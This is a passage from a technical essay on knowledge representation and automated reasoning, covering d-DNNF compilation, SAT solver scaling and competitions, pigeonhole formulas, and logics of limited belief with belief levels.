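Current compilers such as C2D, Dsharp, d4 and SharpSAT-TD produce d-DNNFs in which every disjunction is a test on a single atom, as in the garage circuit. Lagniez and Lonca (2026), in *Enhancing Query Efficiency for d-DNNF Representations Through Preprocessing*, ran d4 on 1,425 benchmark KBs, with a limit of one hour and 32 gigabytes of memory for each. They also tested whether simplifying the KBs first would help:

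| Preparation | KBs compiled |
|---|---|
| None | 1,251 |
| Simplification that preserves equivalence | 1,259 |
| The same, plus removal of defined atoms under a fixed order | 1,298 |
| The same, plus removal of defined atoms under any order | 1,306 |

An atom is defined if the values of other atoms determine its value. For example, if a knowledge base entails that a is true exactly when b is false, the compiler can remove a and recover its value later. Removing defined atoms preserves the number of cases, and it often made later sampling and listing of cases up to ten times faster. The speed-up may not carry over to entailment queries, especially ones that mention the removed atoms.

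The success rate of about 90% is encouraging, but the benchmarks came from earlier research on sampling, and a different collection could be much harder. Xu and colleagues compared d4 with dkc, the first distributed compiler for d-DNNF, on problems from the 2025 Model Counting Competition, with a 15-minute limit. Each dkc worker receives different assumptions about some of the atoms and keeps the resulting circuits in its memory. Together, the circuits form one large disjunction.

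| Compiler | Problems compiled |
|---|---|
| d4 on one machine | 76 |
| dkc, 1 worker | 69 |
| dkc, 2 workers | 83 |
| dkc, 8 workers | 96 |
| dkc, 127 workers | 113 |

With 127 workers, dkc compiled about 50% more problems than d4, but parallel work does not remove the exponential growth. If each additional atom doubled the work, 127 workers could handle only about seven more atoms than one worker could in the same time. On some problems, dkc was slower than d4, probably because dividing up the cases interfered with d4's choice of which atom to split on next.

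Queries are fast once compilation has succeeded. In a separate test on easier KBs, Xu and colleagues ran batches of 500 satisfiability checks, each with some atoms fixed, and a batch usually took less than a tenth of a second. An agent can answer a clause query with one such check by fixing all the clause's literals to false. At this speed, communication between machines takes longer than computation, so a single machine is better than a cluster unless the circuit is too large for its memory.

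All these compilers require propositional KBs. For a KB with quantifiers, a designer can list the individuals and replace each general statement with its instances, but the number of instances grows with the number of individuals. *On Knowledge Compilation For Two-Variable First-Order Logic* (2026) studies how large a d-DNNF must be for a fixed first-order sentence as the domain grows. Kautz and Selman found that best Horn lower bounds still exist for first-order clauses, but that some finite KBs have no finite best Horn upper bound.

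### When the KB changes

Some updates to a compiled KB are easy. For example, replacing atoms with known values takes linear time in a DNNF. Suppose a neighbour reports that Ann took the car, so the agent learns p. It replaces p with "true" in the garage circuit, which leaves r, and then adds p to get p ∧ r.

A new clause is harder to add. For a three-literal clause, the agent can copy the circuit once for each literal, assume that literal in its copy, and join the three copies with "or". The result is still a DNNF but may be three times as large. Ten such clauses could make it 3¹⁰, or 59,049, times as large. The agent could instead leave the circuit unchanged and split on the new clauses during each query, but it might then have to check 59,049 cases every time. Either way, it has to reason by cases again, which compilation was meant to avoid.

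Conjoining two arbitrary DNNFs is intractable unless P = NP. Darwiche and Marquis describe a general method that considers every assignment to the atoms the circuits share, so the work doubles with each shared atom. OBDDs with the same order and structured DNNFs that follow the same tree are easier to combine. But combining two circuits can multiply their sizes, so a long series of updates may still produce an exponentially large circuit.

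Removing a sentence is harder still, because a compiled KB does not record which sentences led to which conclusions. Suppose the agent learns that the garage may not be empty when Ann takes the car, and withdraws ¬p ∨ r. The remaining clauses, p ∨ q and ¬q ∨ r, no longer entail r. The agent can't tell this from the prime implicates p ∨ q and r, so it has to keep the original KB and recompile it without the withdrawn clause.

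If the agent recompiles after every change, compilation saves time overall only if the agent answers enough queries before the next change. For Kautz and Selman's 200-atom KBs, this would take about 300 queries. Russell Greiner and Dale Schuurmans reduced the initial delay by letting the agent start answering queries with rough Horn bounds, which it keeps improving based on the queries it receives.

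## Keeping full logic without a time guarantee

A designer whose KB changes too often to compile can still keep the full language and full entailment. The agent stores whatever it knows and runs the best available reasoner on each query, but some queries will take too long. Doyle and Patil (1991), in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, defended this choice against Levesque and Brachman's case for restricted languages. They drew on experience with NIKL, a 1980s frame language that researchers had used to build medical KBs.

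### Definitions that a restricted language leaves out

Doyle and Patil collected ordinary concepts that are easy to define in logic but that NIKL and its relatives could not express. Four of them are:

- A legally employable person in the US is someone of employable age who is a citizen or a legal immigrant.
- Essential hypertension is high blood pressure that does not come from any of the known causes.
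- A person is at risk of infection if they are in contact with someone who is infected or at risk.
- A tax schedule is progressive if the rate never falls as income rises.

A designer can enter such a concept as a primitive, a name without a definition, but the system then can't recognise examples of it. If a patient's record rules out every known cause of high blood pressure, the system won't conclude that the patient has essential hypertension unless somebody adds that as a separate fact. When researchers rebuilt ABEL, a program for diagnosing acid-base and electrolyte disorders, in NIKL, the system could classify fewer than a third of its concepts. NIKL's restrictions explain only some of the failures, because many medical concepts have no exact definition in any language.

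The designer can also encode the definition outside the system, in program code or in attached data that the reasoner ignores. ABEL and XPLAIN, a program that explained treatments with the heart drug digitalis, originally used the same notion of causation and shared some software, including the part that generated English text. In the NIKL versions, different people encoded causation in different ways, and the two KBs were no longer compatible.

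Moving a definition out of the KB and into outside code also moves the reasoning about it. That code may have to consider the same cases that the language designer wanted to avoid. A complexity result for the language doesn't limit how long the outside code runs, so the guarantee covers only part of the work the agent needs done. How much this matters depends on the subject. EL is sufficient for SNOMED's medical vocabulary, but it can't express the "or" in "legally employable person".

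### Judging a service by its expected utility

Doyle and Patil argued that Levesque and Brachman's robot doesn't have to wait for its reasoner to finish. Computers usually have an abort key, and a reasoner can run as a separate process that the agent interrupts when it needs to act. They also pointed out that a polynomial-time reasoner can still answer too late. Whatever response time a system guarantees, some task needs a faster one, and with a very large KB even linear time may be too slow.

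They proposed to judge a reasoning service by its expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The value of an answer depends on the question, the circumstances, the delay and the answer's reliability. It usually declines gradually as the delay grows, whereas a worst-case standard treats every answer after the deadline as a total failure. Average running time is not the right measure either, because the average may be far from every actual case, just as a bicycle built for the average rider suits nobody if the riders are tall adults and short children.

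Their model of a good service is a librarian, who may provide requested information at once, admit to being unable to help, or offer to find it if the reader can wait. To choose well, the librarian has to know why the reader wants the information and how urgently. A reasoner would likewise need to know the purpose of a query as well as its content.

This standard can favour either side, as some invented figures show. Suppose a restricted service always answers promptly, but answers "unknown" to 10% of queries because it couldn't store the relevant knowledge. An unrestricted service answers 99% of queries promptly and the other 1% late. The unrestricted service is better unless a late answer does more than ten times as much harm as a prompt "unknown", as it might if the robot is standing in the road while it waits. If the robot can interrupt the reasoner, the harm is limited to the time it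 waits before giving up.

Doyle and Patil noted that nobody had shown restricted languages to have higher expected utility than unrestricted ones. They didn't measure the expected utility of unrestricted languages either, and they acknowledged that it is difficult to estimate a tool's performance and the mix of queries it will receive. Their argument shows that worst-case time is an incomplete standard, but whether full logic has higher expected utility depends on how reasoners perform.

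### How conflict-driven solvers work

The best evidence comes from SAT solvers, which can test entailment by checking the KB together with the query's negation. Most modern solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL, which combines case splits with resolution:

1. Guess the value of an atom.
2. Apply unit propagation, and record which clause produced each new literal.
3. If some clause becomes false, resolve it with the recorded clauses, working backwards, until only one of its literals depends on the latest guess.
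4. Store the resulting clause, undo the guesses that led to the conflict, and continue.

The clauses are satisfiable if every atom receives a value without a conflict, and unsatisfiable if a conflict arises when no guesses are in force.

A small example in *Extending CDCL to disjunctions of parity equations* (2026) shows the benefit of learning. With the atoms renamed, its clauses are:

- ¬w ∨ x
- ¬x ∨ y
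- ¬y ∨ z
- ¬y ∨ ¬z

Suppose the solver guesses w. Unit propagation gives x, y and z, which make the last clause, ¬y ∨ ¬z, false. The solver derived z from ¬y ∨ z, so it resolves these two clauses and learns ¬y. It then withdraws the guess, and unit propagation gives ¬x and ¬w. A solver that only went back and tried ¬w could later guess x and reach the same contradiction.

### Performance on industrial problems

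*Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh, 2026) reports that CDCL solvers routinely handle problems from hardware verification, software analysis and planning with millions of atoms and clauses. But success on large problems doesn't show how running time grows. *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured this growth for 766 hardware designs. The study generated up to 100 formulas per design to check whether the circuit can reach an error state in one step, two steps and so on. It compared a CDCL solver with an older kind that splits cases and propagates but does not learn clauses.

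| Growth of solving time | Designs, with clause learning | Designs, without |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 333 | 169 |
| Polynomial, faster than linear | 268 | 272 |
| Exponential | 148 | 236 |
| Unclassified | 17 | 89 |

With clause learning, solving time grew at most polynomially for 78% of the designs. These growth rates come from fitting curves to the measured times, so they don't prove how the solver would behave on larger formulas. But they do show that a method with an exponential worst case can scale well on many real problems while scaling badly on a substantial minority from the same source.

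Researchers can't yet fully explain the difference. The ratio of clauses to atoms, treewidth and the tendency of atoms to form clusters all failed to separate the linear designs from the exponential ones. A newer measure, based on what Singh and colleagues call a proofdoor, did better. A proofdoor is a way to divide a formula into chunks, with short summaries, so that the solver can work through the chunks in order and carry only a summary from each to the next. They proved that formulas with small proofdoors have short resolution proofs, but also that deciding whether a formula has a proofdoor of a given size is NP-hard. A designer therefore can't rely on proofdoors to predict which queries will be slow.

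The annual SAT competitions test solvers on harder problems. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner of the main track solved 327 of 400 problems, or 82%, with a limit of 5,000 seconds for each. Solvers had to supply a proof whenever they answered "unsatisfiable", and a separate program checked it. An agent can therefore have very good grounds for trusting a solver's answer when it gets one.

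SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by the research group that develops the parallel solver Mallob, gives these results for the following year:

| Track in 2026 | Time limit per problem | Problems the winner solved |
|---|---|---|
| Main, one processor core | 5,000 seconds | 276 |
| Parallel, 32 cores | 1,000 seconds | 300 |
| Cloud, 800 cores | 200 seconds | 301 |

The problems change each year, so the lower main-track score doesn't mean that solvers got worse. The 2026 rules allowed between 300 and 600 problems, according to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*. The cloud entry could use five times as much processor time as the parallel one but solved only one more problem.

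An agent that asks a long series of similar questions about one KB would probably have a much higher success rate than these scores, because the SAT Competition favors hard problems. Each team in the main track must submit 20 new problems, and at least ten must be too hard for an older solver, MiniSat, to finish in a minute but solvable by the team's own solver within an hour. We can't tell from the competition how much higher the agent's success rate would be, and propositional results reveal little about queries with quantifiers, on which a complete prover may never stop.

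### Performance on ontologies

The evidence for ontologies, which are KBs made up mainly of definitions and classifications, is less systematic. Doyle and Patil reported that NIKL's classifier needed exponential time in the worst case but responded quickly in practice. It also missed some subsumptions, which they said had not seemed to matter. Peter Patel-Schneider had proved in 1989 that subsumption in NIKL is undecidable, so no classifier for it could be complete.

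Their explanation for the classifier's speed weakens their case somewhat. The classifier is slowest when every concept has a definition, and NIKL's KBs contained many primitives, which left it little to search. Some of these concepts were primitive only because NIKL couldn't express their definitions. A richer language would let designers define them, which would bring the classifier closer to its worst case.

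Reasoners have improved greatly since then. HermiT, for example, accepts both negation and disjunction, which make subsumption at least ExpTime-hard. It comes with Protégé, a popular ontology editor. People use HermiT regularly, which suggests that many real ontologies are far from the worst case. But regular use is weaker evidence than a scaling study, because people may avoid the constructs that make their reasoner slow.

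### Small formulas that remain hard

A formula doesn't have to be large to defeat a CDCL solver. The standard example is the pigeonhole principle, according to which n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n holes. Let $p_{ij}$ mean that pigeon i is in hole j. The clauses state that every pigeon has a hole and that no two pigeons share one:

$$p_{i1} \vee p_{i2} \vee \dots \vee p_{in} \qquad\qquad \neg p_{ik} \vee \neg p_{jk}$$

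Encoding the problem of fitting 11 pigeons into 10 holes takes 110 atoms and 561 clauses, which is a tiny formula by industrial standards. An agent that tries to book 11 simultaneous meetings into 10 rooms faces the same problem.

Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs for pigeonhole formulas grow exponentially with the number of holes. The result doesn't depend on whether P = NP. A standard CDCL solver derives its clauses by resolution, so it also takes exponential time on these formulas, whatever guesses it makes. *Generalizing Boolean Satisfiability I* (2011) attributes the difficulty to counting. One can show that 11 pigeons don't fit into 10 holes by reducing the problem to 10 pigeons and 9 holes, then to 9 and 8, and so on, but these facts are awkward to express as clauses. Any resolution proof must use some extremely long clauses.

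Other methods make counting easier. Cutting planes, a proof system that works with linear inequalities, can in effect add up the holes' capacities to show that at most ten pigeons fit. It has polynomial-size proofs for these formulas, but *On Tackling the Limits of Resolution in SAT Solving* (2017) noted that solver developers had had limited success using it.

Symmetry has proved more useful in practice. *Orbitopal Fixing in SAT* (Anders, Codel and Heule, 2026) describes a program that exploits the interchangeability of the holes. With five pigeons and four holes, it can place pigeon 1 in hole 4, allow pigeon 2 only holes 3 and 4, and bar pigeon 3 from hole 1. If the original formula had a solution, renumbering the holes would give one that meets these conditions. Unit propagation then puts pigeon 2 in hole 3, pigeon 3 in hole 2 and pigeon 4 in hole 1, which leaves no hole for pigeon 5.

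On 137 highly symmetric formulas, including pigeonhole formulas, this preparation cut the average running time of the solver CaDiCaL from 3,139 seconds to 1,250 seconds. On 5,344 problems from past competitions, the average fell only from 1,608 seconds to 1,505 seconds. But 67 of those problems took about a second with the preparation, and CaDiCaL alone could not solve them in 5,000 seconds. The 2026 main-track winner combined the same symmetry program with another solver, Kissat.

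Pigeonhole formulas are therefore no longer a good example of what solvers can't do, but they still show that a KB's size is a poor guide to its difficulty. Whether an agent gets an answer in a second or not at all may depend on whether a programmer anticipated the pattern in its KB.

### What a timeout tells the caller

Doyle and Patil's abort key lets the agent stop reasoning and act, but the agent still has to interpret the interruption. If a full reasoner finishes, the agent learns whether the KB entails the query, but if it runs out of time, the agent learns only that a certain program on a certain machine did not finish. Levesque and Brachman wanted the caller to know in advance what each response would mean. If a classifier can miss some consequences of a definition, the system may interpret the definition differently from the person who wrote it.

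Doyle and Patil thought that a ban on storing difficult sentences demanded too much understanding. Students learn and use formulas before they can work out all that follows from them, and nobody expects a system to reject a fact because it can't derive every consequence. This is a good objection to the ban, but it doesn't help a caller decide what to do when an answer is missing.

Measurements of solvers show that timeouts are unstable. Zhang and colleagues took formulas whose solving time grew linearly and shuffled the order of their clauses and literals, occasionally swapping an atom with its negation. These changes don't affect whether a formula is satisfiable, but solving time rose by 738% on average. With that increase, a ten-second query would take 84 seconds, so an agent with a one-minute limit that answered "yes" before the shuffle would answer "unknown" after it.

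The choice of solver matters too. Biere, who has helped develop several leading solvers, ran past competition winners on the 2022 competition's problems, using the same hardware for each. The 2016 winner solved 237 and the 2021 winner solved 284. An agent could therefore gain new beliefs from a software update without learning anything about the world. Limiting the number of conflicts instead of the number of seconds would remove the effect of the machine's speed, but the result would still depend on the solver's guesses.

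A belief level does not depend on any of these things. In Lakemeyer and Levesque's resolution-based logic, for example, the level at which the agent believes the garage is empty is the same on every computer and for every order of the clauses. A designer can work it out from the KB and the definition of belief and can test whether a program computes it correctly.

Lakemeyer and Levesque point out that a SAT solver can't supply the level as a by-product, because it looks for any contradiction, however many rounds of resolution that takes. If the solver outputs a resolution proof, the depth of that proof is an upper limit on the level of a clause query. But another proof may be much shallower, and showing that the agent does not believe the query at level 3 requires ruling out every proof of depth 3 or less.

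Levels give the clearer answer to Levesque and Brachman's demand, but they don't meet every need that a deadline creates. A query that is not believed at level 2 may still be true, and it may still follow from the KB. The level number also depends on which logic the designer chooses. Even with a polynomial bound for each level, the computation may not finish before the agent has to act, in which case the agent must interrupt it and is left with a timeout.

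### Hard reasoning as an action

Levesque has suggested that an agent should plan its hard reasoning like any other action. Suppose the garage agent is looking for somewhere to park and a quick query returns "unknown". It could reason for another minute, phone Ann, or drive to the garage and look. Each option takes time and may fail, so the agent can compare them as it compares routes. An inference fast enough to run during planning doesn't need to appear in the plan.

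This reduces the disagreement between the two sides. The agent can rely on a limited form of belief with predictable results, and call a full reasoner when the answer is worth the wait. Doyle and Patil's librarian makes much the same choice, but they have the reasoning service decide, so it needs information about the caller's purposes.

Either way, somebody has to forecast how long the reasoning will take, which can be difficult even for a familiar problem. For one of Zhang and colleagues' circuits, solving time grew linearly when the number of steps was even and exponentially when it was odd. An agent that had timed only the even cases would badly underestimate the time needed for the next odd one. Solving time can't always be forecast from theory either, because Singh and colleagues proved that no algorithm can determine in general whether a family of formulas has polynomial-size proofs.

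### Measurements that would decide between the standards

Competition results can't settle the dispute, because they record neither what an answer was worth nor what a restricted language would have left out. A better test would take one application, such as a hospital's diagnostic system, log its queries over several months, and run them through a restricted reasoner, a level-limited one and a full one. The useful measurements would be:

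- how many of the queries depend on knowledge that the restricted language can't express, and how much work it takes to encode that knowledge elsewhere
- how response times are distributed, especially among the slowest queries, with any outside code included
- how much an answer loses in value with each second of delay, and how much harm an "unknown" does
- at which level the agent first believes each conclusion that turns out to matter
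- how often an answer changes when someone shuffles the KB, changes the machine or updates the solver

If timeouts are rare and do little harm, and the same queries succeed after every shuffle, the hospital loses little by going without a time guarantee, and full logic is the better choice. If most useful conclusions appear at level 0 or 1, a level-limited reasoner gives nearly the same answers with a clearer meaning. A restricted language is the better choice if doctors rarely need what it leaves out. The standards conflict most when late answers are rare but disastrous, because a log of several months may not contain one. A designer would then need a proven limit on worst-case running time, or a safe action for the agent to take when no answer arrives.

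## Which inferences should cost nothing

A designer who chooses a level-limited reasoner still has to choose among several logics of belief, which differ mainly in which inferences are free at the lowest level. The table compares four of them: Levesque's 1984 logic of situations, the case-split logic of Liu and colleagues, the resolution logic that Lakemeyer and Levesque published in 2020, and D'Agostino's depth-bounded logic. "Free" means that an agent that believes the premises at some level believes the conclusion at the same level. A number shows how many levels the agent has to go up from level 0 to believe the conclusion.

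| Inference | Situations | Case splits | Resolution | Depth-bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering: from A ∨ B to B ∨ A | free | free | free | 1 |
| De Morgan: from ¬(A ∧ B) to ¬A ∨ ¬B | free | free | free | 1 |
| Distribution: from A ∧ (B ∨ C) to (A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ C) | free | 1 | free | 1 |
| Unit propagation: from p and ¬p ∨ c to c | never | free at level 0 | 1 | free at depth 0 |
| Modus ponens at a fixed level | never | level 0 only | no level | depth 0 only |
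| From A and B to A ∧ B | free | free | free without quantifiers | depth 0 only |

Situations and resolution do well on inferences that rearrange a sentence and badly on those that use a rule. Case splits and D'Agostino's tables do well on the rule inferences and badly on most of the rearrangements. The exceptions for case splits are reordering and the De Morgan law from ¬(A ∧ B) to ¬A ∨ ¬B, which both go through without effort. D'Agostino's tables don't allow that De Morgan law without effort, but they do allow the one from ¬(A ∨ B) to ¬A ∧ ¬B.

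This example illustrates the last entry for depth-bounded logic. Suppose an agent holds a ∨ p, ¬a ∨ p, b ∨ q and ¬b ∨ q. Splitting on a gives p and splitting on b gives q, so p and q each have depth 1. But p ∧ q has depth 2, because no single split gives both. In the case-split logic, the agent can use a different split for each part of a conjunction, so it believes p ∧ q at level 1.

### Why every logic gives something up

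No tractable level could have "free" in every row. Suppose that an agent's beliefs have three properties:

- Tautological entailment: they include every sentence that is true in all the situations where the beliefs are true.
- Excluded middle: they include p ∨ ¬p for every atom p.
- Disjunctive syllogism: if they include A ∨ B and ¬A, they include B, however complicated A is.

Such an agent is logically omniscient. To see why, suppose its beliefs classically entail ψ, and let C be the sentence "some atom is both true and false", written out for the n atoms involved:

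$$C = (p_1 \wedge \neg p_1) \vee \dots \vee (p_n \wedge \neg p_n)$$

1. The agent believes ψ ∨ C. In any situation where all its beliefs are true, excluded middle gives every atom at least one value. If some atom has both values, C is true. Otherwise the situation is an ordinary row of the truth table, and ψ is true there because the beliefs entail it.
2. The agent believes ¬C. In every situation, ¬C is true exactly when p ∨ ¬p is true for each of the n atoms.
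3. By disjunctive syllogism, the agent believes ψ.

Lakemeyer and Levesque prove a version of step 1 for their three-valued worlds. In the garage example, the agent then infers r from r ∨ (p ∧ ¬p) ∨ (q ∧ ¬q) by disjunctive syllogism.

Deciding what this agent believes is therefore as hard as deciding entailment. Giving up excluded middle alone would not make this easier, because a designer could restore it by storing one short clause, p ∨ ¬p, for each atom p. The designer has to choose between tautological entailment and disjunctive syllogism.

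Levesque's 1984 logic and the resolution logic keep tautological entailment. The case-split and depth-bounded logics keep disjunctive syllogism at the lowest level, but not excluded middle. *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (2022) points out that depth 0 has no tautologies.

The garage KB shows how the case-split logic prevents reasoning by cases at level 0, where no splits are allowed. The agent stores ¬p ∨ r and ¬q ∨ r, but at level 0 it does not believe "if Ann or Bob took the car, the garage is empty". Combining the two clauses into that conditional would require a form of distribution. If the agent had the conditional, it could derive r immediately from p ∨ q by modus ponens, and would have reasoned by cases without a split.

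A compromise is still possible, because step 3 of the proof applies disjunctive syllogism to the compound sentence C, whereas unit propagation removes only single literals. A designer could close the KB's clauses under unit propagation and then accept a query if each clause of its CNF is a tautology or contains one of the resulting clauses. The agent could then use both distribution and unit propagation without extra effort, and for propositional KBs the test would take polynomial time as long as the query and each stored sentence are short. The garage example would still need further reasoning, since unit propagation adds nothing to its three clauses.

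Lakemeyer and Levesque would like to make unit propagation free in their logic, but they see two obstacles. Their language has function symbols, so a rule such as "every person's father is a person" would let unit propagation run forever. They also don't yet know how to describe unit propagation in terms of possible worlds.

### A pair of puzzles

Liu and colleagues defend their decision to charge for distribution with two KBs of eight clauses each. Imagine seven people, a to g, and read Pa as "a speaks Polish" and Qa as "a speaks Quechua". The query is whether anybody speaks both languages. The paper lists the clauses in different orders, which hides the fact that the KBs share seven of them:

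- Pa ∨ Pe ∨ Pf
- Pa ∨ Pe ∨ Qf
- Pa ∨ Qe ∨ Pc
- Pa ∨ Qe ∨ Qc
- Qa ∨ Pb ∨ Pd
- Qa ∨ Qb ∨ Pg
- Qa ∨ Qb ∨ Qg

The eighth clause is Qa ∨ Pb ∨ Qc in KB1 and Qa ∨ Pb ∨ Qd in KB2. Only KB2 entails that somebody speaks both languages. To prove it, suppose that nobody does:

1. If a does not speak Polish, then e must speak Polish, since otherwise the first two clauses would make f speak both languages.
2. In the same way, the next two clauses make e speak Quechua, since otherwise c would speak both. But then e speaks both, so a must speak Polish after all.
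3. The other four clauses show, by the same argument with b, d and g, that a speaks Quechua. So a speaks both, which contradicts the assumption.

All eight clauses in KB1 are true if a and d speak only Polish, b and c speak only Quechua, and the others speak neither.

The puzzles contain no negation, and without negation tautological entailment is the same as classical entailment. An agent whose beliefs include everything they tautologically entail must therefore solve KB2 at the lowest level. In the case-split logic, the agent believes the answer to KB2 from level 8 upwards, with one nested split for each clause. If it could split on any literal, as in a later version of the logic, four nested splits would be enough.

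We can rewrite these puzzles as satisfiability problems. If nobody speaks both languages, we can read Qx as ¬Px. The KB therefore entails that somebody speaks both exactly when the rewritten clauses are unsatisfiable. We can turn any set of three-literal clauses into such a puzzle with the same query, "does anybody speak both?", so answering that query is coNP-hard even in data complexity.

The resolution logic allows distribution at level 0 and still has tractable levels because it limits the query in other ways. Suppose the query spells out the seven possibilities, "a speaks both, or b speaks both" and so on. The agent believes this query at level 0. It checks the query by converting it into 128 clauses, one for each way of picking a language for every person, and finding that each contains a clause from KB2. With 30 people there would be more than a billion clauses, but this doesn't contradict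 the tractability theorem, which covers only short queries.

If the query says "somebody" instead, the agent believes it only at level 6 or higher. Level k allows k + 1 substitutions, and the agent has to consider all seven people, because anyone left out could be the only one who speaks both. So even in this logic, the agent can't solve large puzzles of this kind at a low level.

### Chains and checklists

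In the opposite test, which involves no puzzle, an agent stores the fact p₀ and n rules: if p₀ then p₁, if p₁ then p₂, and so on up to pₙ. If unit propagation doesn't count toward the belief level, the agent believes pₙ at level 0 however long the chain is, and the work is proportional to n. In Levesque's 1984 logic, the agent does not even believe p₁.

In the resolution logic, where a conclusion at level k depends on at most 2ᵏ stored clauses, the agent first believes pₙ at level log₂(n + 1), rounded up.

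| Level | Longest chain the agent can follow |
|---|---|
| 0 | no rules |
| 1 | 1 rule |
| 2 | 3 rules |
| 3 | 7 rules |
| 10 | 1,023 rules |
| 20 | 1,048,575 rules |

A logarithm grows slowly, but this growth still matters at the low levels, which take the least computation. At level 2, an agent can't follow four simple rules in a row.

Rules with several conditions take even more rounds. Suppose a passenger may board if ten conditions hold, and the agent has stored each of the ten as a fact. The rule is a clause with ten negated atoms, and each resolution step removes only one of them. The shortened clauses cannot resolve with each other because they contain no complementary literals. The agent therefore needs ten rounds to conclude that the passenger may board, as many as for a chain of 1,023 rules. If unit propagation does not count toward the belief level, the agent believes both conclusions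 at level 0.

The checklist example is a stronger argument than the chain example for not counting unit propagation as effort, since going through ten known facts is very routine reasoning. A designer whose KB consists mostly of rules should prefer a logic that doesn't count these steps. Not counting distribution is more useful when callers word their queries in many different ways.

### What survives at higher levels

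An inference that needs no extra case splits at level 0 may need them at level 1, as modus ponens does in the case-split logic. With the earlier four clauses about a, b, c and d, the agent believes c and "if c then d" at level 1 but d only at level 2, because deriving d requires both premises' splits at once.

Distribution fails at level 1 for the same reason. The agent may need one split to establish A and another to establish B ∨ C. It can then believe A ∧ (B ∨ C) by handling the two parts separately, but it needs both splits at once to find out which of A ∧ B and A ∧ C holds. The reverse inference, from (A ∧ B) ∨ (A ∧ C) to A ∧ (B ∨ C), never requires extra splits, whatever the level.

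Each logic retains a weaker form of modus ponens:

- With case splits, the levels of the two premises add up if one is a literal and the other a clause. For compound sentences without equality, Liu and colleagues prove only that some level is high enough.
- In depth-bounded logic, if A follows at depth j, and B follows at depth k once A is added to the premises, then B follows at depth j + k.
- With resolution, modus ponens costs one level when the first premise is an atom, and can cost more when it is compound. The garage KB is equivalent to p ∨ q together with "if p or q, then r", and the agent needs two levels to reach r.

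Conjunction causes trouble in the resolution logic when the parts contain quantifiers, as in the earlier example of the car and the keys, where the agent believes each part at level 1 but the conjunction only at level 3. In general, suppose the agent believes one sentence at level i and another at level j. It may have used i + 1 substitutions for one and j + 1 for the other, and the conjunction may require every combination. It therefore believes the conjunction by level

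$$(i+1)(j+1)-1.$$

An agent may need a much higher level to believe a conjunction than to believe each of its parts. Suppose there are ten objects, and for each one the agent knows only that Ann or Bob has it. For each object, the agent believes at level 1 that someone has it. But there are 1,024 ways to assign the objects to Ann and Bob, so the agent does not believe the conjunction of all ten sentences until level 1,023. In the case-split logic, it believes the same conjunction at level 1. A caller who knows about this problem can avoid it by asking the ten questions separately.

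Similarly, an agent can believe every instance of a general statement at a level where it doesn't believe the statement itself. An example is "nothing is both parcel 40 and parcel 41". For any particular named thing, the agent believes at level 0 that it isn't parcel 40 or isn't parcel 41, because the logic treats different standard names as names of different things. To believe the general statement, the agent has to reason about an arbitrary new name, which takes rounds of resolution with the laws of equality. Lakemeyer and Levesque prove that both closures hold "eventually", meaning that if the agent believes all the parts or all the instances at one level, it believes the whole at some level. With case splits, both closures hold at every level.

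### Should an agent believe equivalent sentences alike?

A logic of limited belief cannot require an agent to believe any two classically equivalent sentences at the same level, because that would bring back logical omniscience. If φ entails ψ, then φ is equivalent to φ ∧ ψ. An agent that believes φ would therefore believe φ ∧ ψ, and so would believe ψ. The designer of such a logic has to choose which equivalent sentences to treat differently.

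Some distinctions that existing logics draw are hard to defend. Suppose an agent stores only p ∨ q, "Ann or Bob took the car". The table gives the lowest level at which the agent believes each query. For Levesque's logic of situations, level 0 means explicit belief.

| Query | Situations and resolution | Case splits | Depth-bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| q ∨ p | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ¬¬p ∨ q | 0 | 1 | 1 |
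| (p ∨ q) ∨ (r ∧ s) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p ∨ (q ∨ (r ∧ s)) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The case-split logic treats "if A then B" as an abbreviation for ¬A ∨ B, so it writes "if Ann did not take the car, Bob did" as ¬¬p ∨ q. Taken literally, the definitions do not count this sentence as a clause, because ¬¬p is not a literal. The agent can therefore believe the sentence only if it believes ¬¬p or believes q, and it believes neither because it doesn't know who took the car. The last two queries differ only in their brackets, but p and q form a clause of their own only in the earlier one.

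A designer can easily repair these defects by deleting double negations and unnecessary brackets before the agent considers a query. Distribution has no such easy repair, because multiplying out a long sentence can make it exponentially longer.

Klassen and colleagues faced a similar problem with conjunction. They considered requiring an agent that holds two pieces of information to also hold their combination, but rejected this because the agent would then believe every consequence of its information in Kleene's three-valued logic. Combining the eight clauses of KB2, for example, means considering up to 3⁸, or 6,561, ways to choose a literal from each. They instead let the agent believe a conjunction whenever it believes both parts. As a result, belief depends on how a formula is written, and an agent may believe (A ∨ ¬B) ∧ B at some level without believing A ∧ B at that level.

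It is sensible for an artificial agent to treat equivalent sentences alike whenever a fast procedure can give them a common form. A fast procedure can do this for sentences that differ by reordering, regrouping, double negation or De Morgan's laws, but it can handle distribution only when the sentences are short. The relevant evidence is a proof that the procedure is fast and a record of how often rewording a query changes the agent's answer in practice.

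A theory of human belief needs different evidence. Klassen and colleagues want a logic to identify the inferences that are reasonably easy, and they note that common sense does not include solving complicated puzzles. Liu and colleagues invite readers to work out which of their two KBs entails the answer. Most readers will find this hard, which is a good reason not to treat unlimited distribution as effortless. But that difficulty doesn't justify counting a single step from p ∧ (q ∨ r) to (p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ r) as effort, because hardly anyone would call that step a puzzle.

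If levels measured human effort, the resolution logic would imply that a ten-item checklist is as hard as a chain of 1,023 rules, and the case-split logic would imply that such a chain is no harder than a single rule. Neither seems likely. Experimenters could time people on short and long versions of the chain, the checklist and the puzzle to see which steps they find easy.

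## How much reasoning is enough, and what it costs to raise the level

Belief levels are useful only if low levels give an agent most of the conclusions it needs. Schwering limits case splits on the hypothesis that "perhaps no more than one or two" are enough in many practical tasks. Chen and colleagues expect the same for the average problem a person or robot faces in daily life. Nobody can prove such a claim, because it depends on which problems come up. How much more computation a higher level requires is a mathematical question, and researchers have answered much of it for logics based on case splits.

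### The price of another split

Let |KB| and |α| be the lengths of the KB and the query. For propositional KBs, Schwering's procedure decides whether the agent believes α at level k in time

$$O\big(2^k\,(|KB|+|\alpha|)^{k+3}\big).$$

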